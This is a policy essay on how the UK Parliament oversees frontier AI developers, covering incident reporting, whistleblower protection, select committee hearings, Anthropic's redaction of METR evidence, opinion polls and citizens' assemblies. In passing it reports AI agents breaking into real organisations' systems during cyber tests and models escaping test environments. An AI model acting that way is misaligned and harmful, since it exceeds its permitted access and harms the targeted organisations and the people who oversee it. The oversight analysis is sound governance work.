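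Companies most often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of computing power or training methods could help competitors, and that news of a big shift towards automated research might push rivals to speed up. They propose giving the public summaries and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the detail under a duty of confidence, with some facts published after a delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record's existence should never be secret, even if its contents are, and that whoever withholds something should say why and until when. Such a rule would have let Anthropic keep its training methods secret, but the public would have known when to expect the rest.

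Confidential reporting weakens democratic oversight because voters would have to trust a regulator whose evidence they cannot see. Britain handles a similar problem with its intelligence services through the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its nine MPs and peers read secret material and publish reports, with asterisks where the government has insisted on cuts. A similar committee for frontier AI could check whether the regulator had understood the evidence and whether each redaction was necessary. Its members would need technical staff, and the Prime Minister should have less say over its reports than over the intelligence committee's.

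### Reporting incidents

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the worst incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers themselves. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the Minister for AI on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in effect answered her question by placing the absence of mandatory incident reporting sixth in its list of gaps.

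A reporting duty has to specify when the clock starts as well as how long a company has. The cyber bill would require essential services to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The clock normally starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, but OpenAI's engineers saw the strange traffic two months before they understood it. If the clock started only when a company understood what it had seen, companies that investigated slowly would get more time. It would be better to start it at a sign that anyone can recognise, such as a model under test reaching a computer outside the test.

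To disclose incidents, companies also have to look for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The search missed some records, which contained a fourth case from January. Staff found it seven months later, in August, because they were preparing files for METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million records. Software marked 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for closer review by Claude, which found no other case as serious.

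A law that punished every incident would discourage companies from looking for them. The regulator should save its heaviest penalties for companies that report late or hide what they find, and let a company that reports promptly keep working once it has fixed the fault. GovAI also wants independent investigations whose lessons reach the whole industry. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation. Officials in California said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

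### Protecting staff who speak out

Every duty described so far depends on the company telling the truth, and often only its staff know when it has not. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence to MPs in October 2026. The tenth gap the Committee identified is that British law does not protect such people enough.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects some whistleblowers. An employer may not dismiss or punish a worker for revealing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, provided the worker reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest. Compensation has no upper limit. The worker can report to the employer or a listed regulator, but can go to the press only under stricter conditions.

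The engineer who found the hospital flaw would have a reasonable claim, since the model threatens patients' health. A colleague who discovered that the company had misled AISI would have a weaker one, because AISI's tests are voluntary and misleading it may not break the law. Statutory duties on access and reporting would close much of that gap by themselves. If the law required developers to disclose test results, anyone who revealed a hidden result would be exposing a breach of the law.

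Parliament would still need to name a body that understands frontier AI and can receive these reports in confidence. It would also need to extend protection to self-employed contractors, whom the Act mostly leaves out. Parliament could do little for an engineer in San Francisco, who would need protection under American law.

Fear of losing money can silence people as effectively as fear of dismissal. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the story appeared. British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, but someone who could lose valuable shares may not want to be the first to test that law. A new Act could make it an offence for a developer even to offer such a term.

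## How Parliament questions developers and ministers

Until Parliament imposes duties of that kind, MPs have to ask for information about frontier AI. They can question ministers in the chamber or in writing, and they question the companies mainly through select committees.

### What a select committee can do

Most Commons select committees examine the spending, administration and policy of one government department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has eleven members, seven of them Labour. Its powers come mainly from Standing Order No. 152, one of the permanent rules of the House. It can send for "persons, papers and records" and hire specialist advisers. It chooses its own inquiries, so ministers cannot stop it from investigating an awkward subject. Members try to agree reports unanimously, because ministers find it hard to dismiss criticism from their own party's MPs.

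An inquiry normally begins with a call for written evidence, followed by public hearings. The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents anyone from suing witnesses in a British court over what they tell a committee, and an Act of 1892 makes it a crime to punish them for it. These protections help a former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement, although neither law binds a court in California.

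A precise question can establish a fact that ministers have not volunteered. On 25 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which UK regulators could block an AI system before deployment. The uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that he mentioned the legal conditions for automated decisions about people but said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. She then asked whether Britain lacked the kind of prior approval it requires for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, and pointed to AISI's voluntary testing. In September the committee called for a law to fill that gap.

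Ministers were due to reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights about that report by mid-November, and are due to reply to the business committee by mid-January. Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber task leading models could finish reliably in AISI's tests had been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grows by about a third in the two months a committee waits for a reply.

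### What happens when a witness refuses

Committees nearly always invite witnesses before they summon them, and most people come. If someone ignores a formal summons, the committee can ask the whole House to find them in contempt for obstructing Parliament's work. The threat of bad publicity is often enough to make a reluctant witness attend. In 2016 Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, at first refused to appear before the business committee. He eventually came, and admitted that the company had in effect paid some warehouse workers less than the minimum wage.

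A witness who refuses to give evidence to Parliament risks little beyond bad publicity. The Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused in 2018 to give evidence about disinformation, even after the House ordered him to. The House admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the Prime Minister's most senior adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

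The Commons has even less power over people abroad. In March 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited Mark Zuckerberg to explain how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He declined, and Facebook sent its chief technology officer instead. The committee counted about forty points that the officer did not fully answer. Zuckerberg did testify to the US Congress that April, and he met leaders of the European Parliament in May. A summons has no force outside the UK, so the committee's chair, Damian Collins, warned that it would summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the country.

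In November 2018 parliamentarians from nine countries met in Westminster to question Zuckerberg. He stayed away again, and Facebook sent Richard Allan, a policy executive who also sat in the House of Lords. Allan answered questions beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it. The committee later accused Zuckerberg of showing contempt for Parliament, but he suffered no penalty.

The committee had more success that month with Ted Kramer, who was in London. He ran a small American company that was suing Facebook, and he had copies of internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed. Collins sent the Serjeant at Arms, the official in charge of order in the Commons, to Kramer's hotel. Kramer handed over the emails, and the committee published about 250 pages of them. A committee can obtain a foreign company's confidential documents only if someone brings them into the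 country.

Even within the UK, a Commons committee cannot compel MPs or peers to attend, so ministers attend only by convention. Most committees have fewer than ten staff, and few of those staff could tell from a safety test's results whether a model was dangerous. AISI's researchers are better placed to judge, but they work for the government the committee is scrutinising.

### The hearing of 13 October

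Byrne's committee had spent the first part of 2026 on AI and the economy. The transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows that when three ministers appeared on 8 July, most of the questions concerned growth, data centres and dependence on the United States. Byrne noted that Washington had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models, and asked how the country could reduce its dependence. Narayan proposed securing enough critical inputs such as chips, buying them from more suppliers, and building British products in a few chosen fields. This is a reasonable plan for chips, but it would take years to give Britain any leverage over a company that was withholding a model.

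The summer's incidents changed the agenda of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 22 September it invited four developers to a hearing three weeks later. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included questions they could expect, such as whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. It also asked whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by models and signs that human control was failing, and what would stop competition from driving down safety standards.

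The committee set aside an afternoon for three panels, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Aengus Lynch (AI researcher), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
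| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) |

On the first panel, Kokotajlo told MPs he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that OpenAI had stopped staff from publishing some research and forecasts. Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. MPs also heard that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance that AI was plotting against humanity.

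This is better evidence of the companies' culture than of their current models. Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since. The 5% figure is one person's guess, reported second hand. But if a company suppresses unwelcome forecasts, former staff are among the few people who can tell Parliament.

The committee put the first panel's evidence directly to the companies. Byrne said afterwards, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that MPs had found "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Byrne wants new laws and had just opened an inquiry to propose them, so he had a reason to stress the disagreement.

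The format also limited what MPs could learn. Four companies shared an hour, an average of fifteen minutes each, including questions. They sent mainly policy executives and no chief executives. A policy executive can explain a company's position but usually cannot say why engineers ignored a warning, or promise to delay a release. Anthropic's witness was a peer, so the committee could not have compelled him to attend.

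Lord Booth-Smith had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. Dame Chi Onwurah raised a similar case in the September House of Commons letter that asked about incident reporting. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop him passing on commercially valuable information. Neither appointment proves wrongdoing, but MPs who want to question Anthropic about its influence in government may end up questioning people who used to work in government.

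The officials on the last panel made the most important admission. According to Byrne, they conceded that the government had still not decided how or when to act. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models more than two years earlier. The officials could not fairly be blamed, because the decision belongs to ministers, and no minister was on the panel to explain the delay.

New York City Council members had struggled as MPs did. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that the same four companies had faced the council eight days earlier, and none of them could say how big the risk was. Calling companies as witnesses doesn't guarantee an answer, particularly when they may not know it themselves.

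The committee will keep its inquiry open so it can return to unanswered questions and check whether companies and ministers keep their promises. It agreed its first report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, which is fast for Parliament.

### The evidence Anthropic would not share

The next dispute was over METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which had appeared on 5 November with most of its strongest evidence removed. On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version.

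In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter sent on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the missing material. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the material was commercially sensitive and, as the company had said before, could help its rivals. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that this was a reason not to publish the material, but not to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December.

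Byrne is right about the distinction. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, a private American organisation that voters cannot remove. But Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable, because a document that could speed up a rival developer would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a committee of eleven MPs is not set up to guard it.

If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could order its London office to produce the report. The order would have some force if a copy is in London, as Kramer's emails were. If the only copies are in California, the committee could do little except complain to the House, which might admonish those responsible. The government could do more because it is negotiating with Anthropic over AISI's access and buys the company's products, but only if ministers wanted to help.

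### The Prime Minister's four principles

The Liaison Committee is the only committee that regularly questions the Prime Minister. It consists mainly of the chairs of the other select committees, so Byrne attends as a member. Each sitting covers the whole of government, and the transcript in its *Work of the Prime Minister* (2025) records 95 questions to Keir Starmer in July 2025. When Andy Burnham gave evidence on 30 November 2026, Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without people closely involved.

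Burnham answered by reading from AISI's letter. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's two directors told him that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. De Zoete had given evidence to Byrne's committee less than seven weeks earlier.

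Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that Byrne published. Some of that rise may reflect victims who have learned to recognise AI's part in an attack, but it is a large change for one month. He then set out four principles:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
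2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts, perhaps working inside the companies, check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Governments and developers seek the greatest benefit from AI while closing down the risks, and keep powerful models with "good actors" and away from bad ones.

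The second and third principles would close two of the ten gaps in the business committee's report if they became law. The control principle is vaguer, because Burnham did not say who would intervene. Either a company stopping its own model or a regulator ordering the company to stop it would satisfy the wording. The last principle requires somebody to decide which actors are good. Developers now make that decision when they choose who gets early access to a model.

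Byrne then asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted so much of METR's evidence. Burnham said he had spoken directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. But a company may want rules in general and still refuse to hand over a particular document, as Anthropic did four days later.

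The session drew attention to the subject. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read out a warning from his own experts, and few hearings about AI had produced anything as quotable. PoliticsHome published *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) the same afternoon. Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" ahead of Britain's G20 presidency, not as the outline of a bill. Six days later, the Business Secretary rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI.

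### Debates and written questions

MPs outside the government can also raise a subject in a debate. An adjournment debate is the easiest to get. It usually lasts half an hour at the end of the day, with one MP speaking and a minister replying. There is normally no vote, so the MP hopes for a commitment or at least a clear statement of policy.

Ben Lake secured a debate on advanced AI in autumn 2026. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, limits on the development of superintelligence and an international agreement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected the debate to take place on the evening of 26 October, but on 18 November Davies still described it as forthcoming. The Commons may have postponed it, or the later article may have been out of date.

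MPs had discussed the dangers of AI at length before Lake's debate. Westminster Brief has the text of a debate on AI safety from 10 December 2025. If Davies was right that Lake's was the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, the earlier one must have had a different focus or taken place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, which hosts much of its backbench business.

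Neither Lake's campaign nor the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians changed the policy. On 11 September, the day of the letter, Lord Goldsmith, one of its signatories, asked what the government was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 28 September by restating the policy of regulation at the point of use and describing AISI's contacts with its foreign counterparts. He did not mention any talks about regulating superintelligence.

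Written questions take an MP very little effort and put an answer on the record, but the minister chooses how much to say. On 30 November David Reed, a Conservative, asked whether the Foreign Secretary had spoken to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause its next model and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. He used a "named day" question, which lets an MP specify the date for the answer.

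In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 3 December that Britain and the United States talked regularly about AI. He cited a meeting of G7 foreign ministers on 9 and 10 November, but that was almost three weeks before Anthropic announced its pause, so the meeting cannot have been about it. Elmore did not say whether anyone had raised either subject since. He also announced that AISI would publish details of proposed international technical standards before the G20 met in Miami. Standards could help a regulator test models consistently, but they would not oblige a developer to submit its models for testing.

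### Would a stronger committee have learned more?

Several proposals would give legislators more power over developers and ministers. The events of October 2026 are a good test of these proposals, because the companies came when invited and the officials had no policy to announce.

A joint AI committee of both Houses would bring together overlapping work. That autumn, Byrne's committee, Onwurah's committee and the Joint Committee on Human Rights were all asking ministers about overlapping parts of AI policy. The arrangement is familiar, since the human rights committee has six MPs and six peers, and Onwurah joined its February session with Narayan as a guest. On 13 October, Lord Tarassenko, a professor of engineering, could have questioned the companies as a member of a joint AI committee. Better questions might have made it harder for a policy executive to answer in generalities. But the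 committee would have had no stronger powers over documents or people abroad, and ministers can manage one committee more easily than three.

A committee for AI modelled on the Intelligence and Security Committee could read secret evidence. De Zoete could have told its members in private which recent models AISI had tested, which ones developers had withheld, and what AISI had found but not published. Anthropic would also have had less reason to fear a leak of METR's evidence. The existing committee oversees intelligence agencies, however, so an AI version would need a new legal right to see companies' papers. It should also control when it publishes, since in 2019 Boris Johnson was able to delay the intelligence committee's report on Russia until after a general election.

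If members had met in secret in October and de Zoete had told them about a serious danger in a model that millions of people were using, they could have pressed ministers in private. But they could not have told their constituents or explained in a debate why the law had to change. A secret committee would therefore work best alongside public hearings.

Another proposal would require governments to notify legislators of certain uses of AI. American presidents already have to tell Congress's intelligence committees about covert operations. A British version might require ministers to tell a committee when the police, army or intelligence agencies start to use frontier AI to choose targets or watch large numbers of people. This would help guard against government misuse of AI, but it would have changed very little on 13 October, because the summer's incidents had mostly happened in developers'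 tests.

Parliament would have learned more under a wider duty. If developers had been required to notify it whenever a model escaped a test, MPs would not have had to wait for companies to announce the incidents when they chose. If ministers had been required to report every model that a developer withheld from AISI, members could have questioned Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 on the basis of an official notice instead of a newspaper story. But a committee with eight staff could easily overlook an important notice among hundreds about minor faults.

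The proposed joint select committee of the US Congress would have the great advantage of sitting in the country where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. If Congress gave it subpoena power, it could order chief executives to testify and companies to produce documents, including METR's full evidence. Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in prison for it in 2024. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company with allies in the administration might risk defying a subpoena.

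Congress tried something similar with another dangerous technology in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the American nuclear programme. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and it knew far more than an ordinary committee. But it also came to champion the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee whose members depended on developers for briefings could also start promoting the industry it oversaw.

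An American committee sitting in October 2026 might have forced Altman or Amodei to explain under oath who had ignored which warnings. Byrne's committee could have watched the hearing and read any documents the Americans published, but it would have had no right to the rest. The American members deciding what to release would have answered to US voters.

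## What the public wants and how it can take part

Legislators who question developers often say that voters want stricter rules. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones said that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He was citing an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 UK adults, conducted in September 2025.

Parker (2025), an associate director of the institute, gives a slightly different account in *Great (public) expectations*. She writes that 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was "not at all" important. Support was 89% for letting the government or regulators halt the use of a harmful tool, 85% for letting them remove it from public access, and 82% for compulsory safety tests.

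The version that reached the Lords, which also appeared in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, seems to combine these answers. That isn't badly misleading, because each answer was very popular. But the poll doesn't show that 89% want a new body, because someone who trusts the existing regulators could also have said that independent regulation is important.

### What other polls found

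YouGov polled people for Diffusion's *UK Compass* in December 2025. Asked to choose between two statements, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, and 10% preferred to trust the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. Most people in a Tony Blair Institute survey that Diffusion cites also thought the government should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster.

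King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports that the same survey found strong support for tighter regulation.

A US survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that two in three people thought the government had done too little to rein in AI. Democrats, independents and Republicans gave similar answers (ScienceBlog, *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*), although the parties' supporters disagree widely on most other issues.

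The *ICS.AI survey* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) reports that half of Britons think the government is too slow on AI. This is hard to interpret, because a person who wants more AI in hospitals and a person who wants it banned there could both hold this view.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 1,928 UK adults, September 2025 | A research body that the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, funds; it favours stronger AI law |
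| Diffusion | 2,911 UK adults, December 2025 | Diffusion, which advises campaigners on how to argue for regulation, with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity |
| Tony Blair Institute | 3,727 UK adults, May and June 2025 | A think tank with large donations from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle |
| King's College London | UK public, April 2026 | A university |
| ICS.AI | 2,000 UK adults, June 2026 | A company that sells AI to public bodies |
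| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US citizens, February and March 2026 | An endowed research centre at the University of Pennsylvania |

### What the polls leave out

In a survey of 1,928 people, sampling error would normally move a result of 89% by no more than about 1.4 percentage points either way. The wording of a question can change the result much more.

People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, so Diffusion made respondents choose between two. In its survey, adding one word also lowered net favourability (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one), from −24 for "AI technology companies" to −33 for "US AI technology companies". To measure how wording affects support for a regulator, a pollster would have to put different versions of the question to random halves of the same sample.

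Some people also give opinions about things they know little about. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74% supported making AISI a regulator. ControlAI campaigns for such a regulator and commissioned the poll from YouGov. Diffusion found that 54% of people had no opinion of AISI, so many of ControlAI's respondents were probably reacting to the question's description of it. The result is therefore weak evidence for choosing AISI over a new body.

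In Diffusion's survey, 44% of people strongly preferred government powers and another 34% somewhat preferred them, so more than half of the supporters felt strongly. But in the ICS.AI survey, 13% named AI as their biggest concern, compared with 71% who named the cost of living. A party could therefore drop its promise of an AI law without losing many votes over it. Diffusion argues that supporters of regulation are more politically active than its opponents, but people who sign petitions don't necessarily choose a party because of AI.

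Few of the poll questions mention a drawback of regulation. In the Ada Lovelace poll, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. But people were much more divided when the question mentioned other countries. Parker reports that 38% thought it important to keep up with them even if that meant lighter rules, and Clement-Jones told peers that 48% rejected this. YouGov found 47% in favour of a tax on AI and 20% against. The Business Secretary fears that Britain would lose access to the best models if it passed a law, so it would be more useful to ask whether people would accept getting each new model six months late.

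### How a citizens' assembly works

Informing people before asking them is one way to get more considered answers. In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gave Americans background and arguments for and against each AI policy in a survey that took about twenty minutes. A citizens' assembly gives its members several days and lets them question experts and one another.

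Climate Assembly UK, which six Commons select committees commissioned in 2019, followed the usual steps:

1. **Selection by lot.** The organisers wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and 1,748 people offered to take part.
2. **Balancing the sample.** A computer picked 110 of them to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. It also matched them on how worried they were about climate change, because otherwise too many enthusiasts might have joined. In the end 108 took part.
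3. **Evidence.** Over six weekends in 2020, members heard from scientists, campaigners and others who disagreed about what to do, and asked them questions.
4. **Deliberation.** Members discussed the options in small groups, with a trained facilitator at each table to stop confident speakers from dominating.
5. **Recommendations.** They voted by secret ballot, and the organisers published the results in September.
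6. **Reply.** The committees used the report in their own work, but no law obliged ministers to answer it.

The lottery is not fully random, because only about 6% of the households produced a volunteer, and volunteers probably have more free time and confidence than their neighbours. The computer can correct for age but not for traits nobody measured. A vote among 108 people also has a margin of error of about nine points, so an assembly is a poor way to measure current public opinion. It does show what a varied group concludes after studying the subject, which partly answers the objection that voters know too little.

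Whoever chooses the speakers at a public consultation can influence what participants conclude. When the innovation charity Nesta consulted people about an AI tool for social care, support rose as they learned how it worked, according to TechRound. This may be because they became better informed or because they heard mainly from people who liked the tool. An independent panel should therefore approve the list of speakers, which for consultations on frontier AI should include both developers and their critics.

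### Assemblies on AI

The British exercise with the clearest effect was on a narrow question. In 2019 two citizens' juries, which are smaller versions of a citizens' assembly, met for five days each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The organisers recruited 18 people for each jury to reflect the wider population. They asked the jurors whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible, or less accurate but able to explain its decisions.

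Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* that jurors strongly preferred accuracy when the system diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients. They cared more about explanations when it shortlisted job applicants or dealt with offenders. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries and told organisations in its 2020 guidance to fit their explanations to the setting.

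The juries succeeded partly because a regulator was already writing guidance and needed an answer to the question it had asked. The Citizens' Biometrics Council, which the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in 2020, had no such sponsor. Its fifty members considered technologies such as face recognition and made thirty recommendations, including new legislation and an independent oversight body. Parker noted in December 2025 that the government was "finally consulting" on a law for police use of biometrics, almost five years after the Council reported. The Council may have helped to keep the subject under discussion, but nobody can show that it caused the consultation.

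Frontier AI has received less attention. During the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the nonprofit Connected by Data convened a People's Panel of eleven people chosen by lot, who attended public events alongside the summit. They asked for a global body to govern AI and for a system in Britain that gave citizens a central role in decisions. No minister had to respond, and the panel was too small to have much political influence.

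### Exercises that developers ran

Developers also held larger exercises, mostly between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments under its Democratic Inputs to AI program, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions and software for finding proposals that opposing groups could both support. They found that people often changed their minds and that those who rarely go online were hard to recruit.

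OpenAI then set up a small team to collect public views. In August 2025 the company compared the judgements of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the rules that people disagreed with and postponed or rejected other changes.

In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from the public. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and correct its own answers. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, the company invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Staff removed duplicates and rewrote the popular statements as a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's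 own.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test. The company didn't sell that model. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

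Meta ran its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots online in small groups and answered the same questions before and after. Most accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it. Meta held another forum in five other countries in 2024 and said the results would inform its work.

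Critics object that the company keeps the final decision, and this was true in all three cases. The companies chose the subjects and decided which results to adopt. They asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to release a model or how much risk its release could impose on others. Control over the questions matters as much as control over the result. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, which a public forum would have been very unlikely to approve.

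Like developers that consult the public, governments keep the final decision after a citizens' assembly, but voters can remove a government that ignores them. The developers' exercises also had some value as research, since Anthropic showed that ordinary people can write principles that work in training.

A company can bind itself to some extent. Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020, and Meta promised to obey its rulings on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. But the Board's recommendations on wider policy are only advisory, and Meta wrote the terms of the arrangement. An AI developer could promise to respect a risk limit set by an assembly, but it could also withdraw that promise if keeping it became expensive.

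### A Warnock commission for AI

In the Lords debate of June 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding proposed a public inquiry and asked why the government had not set up a commission like the Warnock committee on embryo research. She wanted it to lead to a Green Paper setting out options for discussion, and then a White Paper stating the government's plans. She thought existing regulators could not settle the moral and social questions on their own, and that doing nothing would lead to calls to ban the technology, as it had with social media. The Labour peer Baroness Antrobus said she was "much persuaded". Baroness Lloyd did not mention the idea in her main reply for the government.

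The precedent took longer than its reputation suggests:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1978 | Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England |
| July 1982 | The government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock |
| July 1984 | The committee recommended a licensing authority and a legal limit of 14 days on keeping embryos for research |
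| 1985 | A bill to ban embryo research won a large majority at second reading in the Commons but ran out of time; doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body |
| December 1986 | The government published a consultation paper |
| November 1987 | It published a White Paper |
| November 1990 | The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received Royal Assent |
| August 1991 | The new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began licensing clinics and research |

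If ministers appointed an AI commission in January 2027 and each step took as long as it did then, the commission would report in January 2029, Parliament would pass an Act in spring 2035, and the regulator would start work in February 2036. If the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can finish kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold by the time the commission reported.

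However, the committee took only two years, and the politicians took the next six. They spent much of that time on a real moral disagreement. Three of the Warnock committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. In April 1990, MPs approved research by 364 to 193 in a free vote, in which parties don't tell their members how to vote. The long argument is probably one reason the law has lasted, and it supports Harding's point about trust.

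The 14-day limit also helped. The committee chose it because a structure called the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at about 15 days. Scientists disagreed about whether this marked a moral boundary, but inspectors could easily check compliance by counting the days. No equally simple line separates safe AI models from dangerous ones, and proposing a workable line would be the most useful thing an AI commission could do.

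Waiting for the commission before passing any law would be a mistake. IVF clinics treated one patient at a time and were mostly willing to follow the voluntary body's rules, while a frontier model can reach millions of people in a day. Parliament could pass a short Act, expiring after three years, that requires incident reports and lets a regulator halt a dangerous release. Harding warned against hurried emergency legislation, but the expiry date would force MPs to reconsider the Act once the commission had reported.

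Ministers chose Warnock's members, so a commission like it does not by itself let the public take part. An AI commission could hold a citizens' assembly on how much risk is acceptable and publish the assembly's answer beside its own. People from outside the profession can also keep a role after a commission finishes. The 1990 Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the embryology authority, and an AI Act could likewise bar developers' current and former staff from chairing an AI regulator.

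### A duty to respond

When the British government consults the public, it must consider the responses conscientiously, and courts have sometimes quashed decisions when it did not. But ministers can still reject every response. Lord Holmes's bill would add a duty to engage the public on AI, but no duty to respond to what people say.

A political promise is not much safer. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention of 2019–20. He then rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others.

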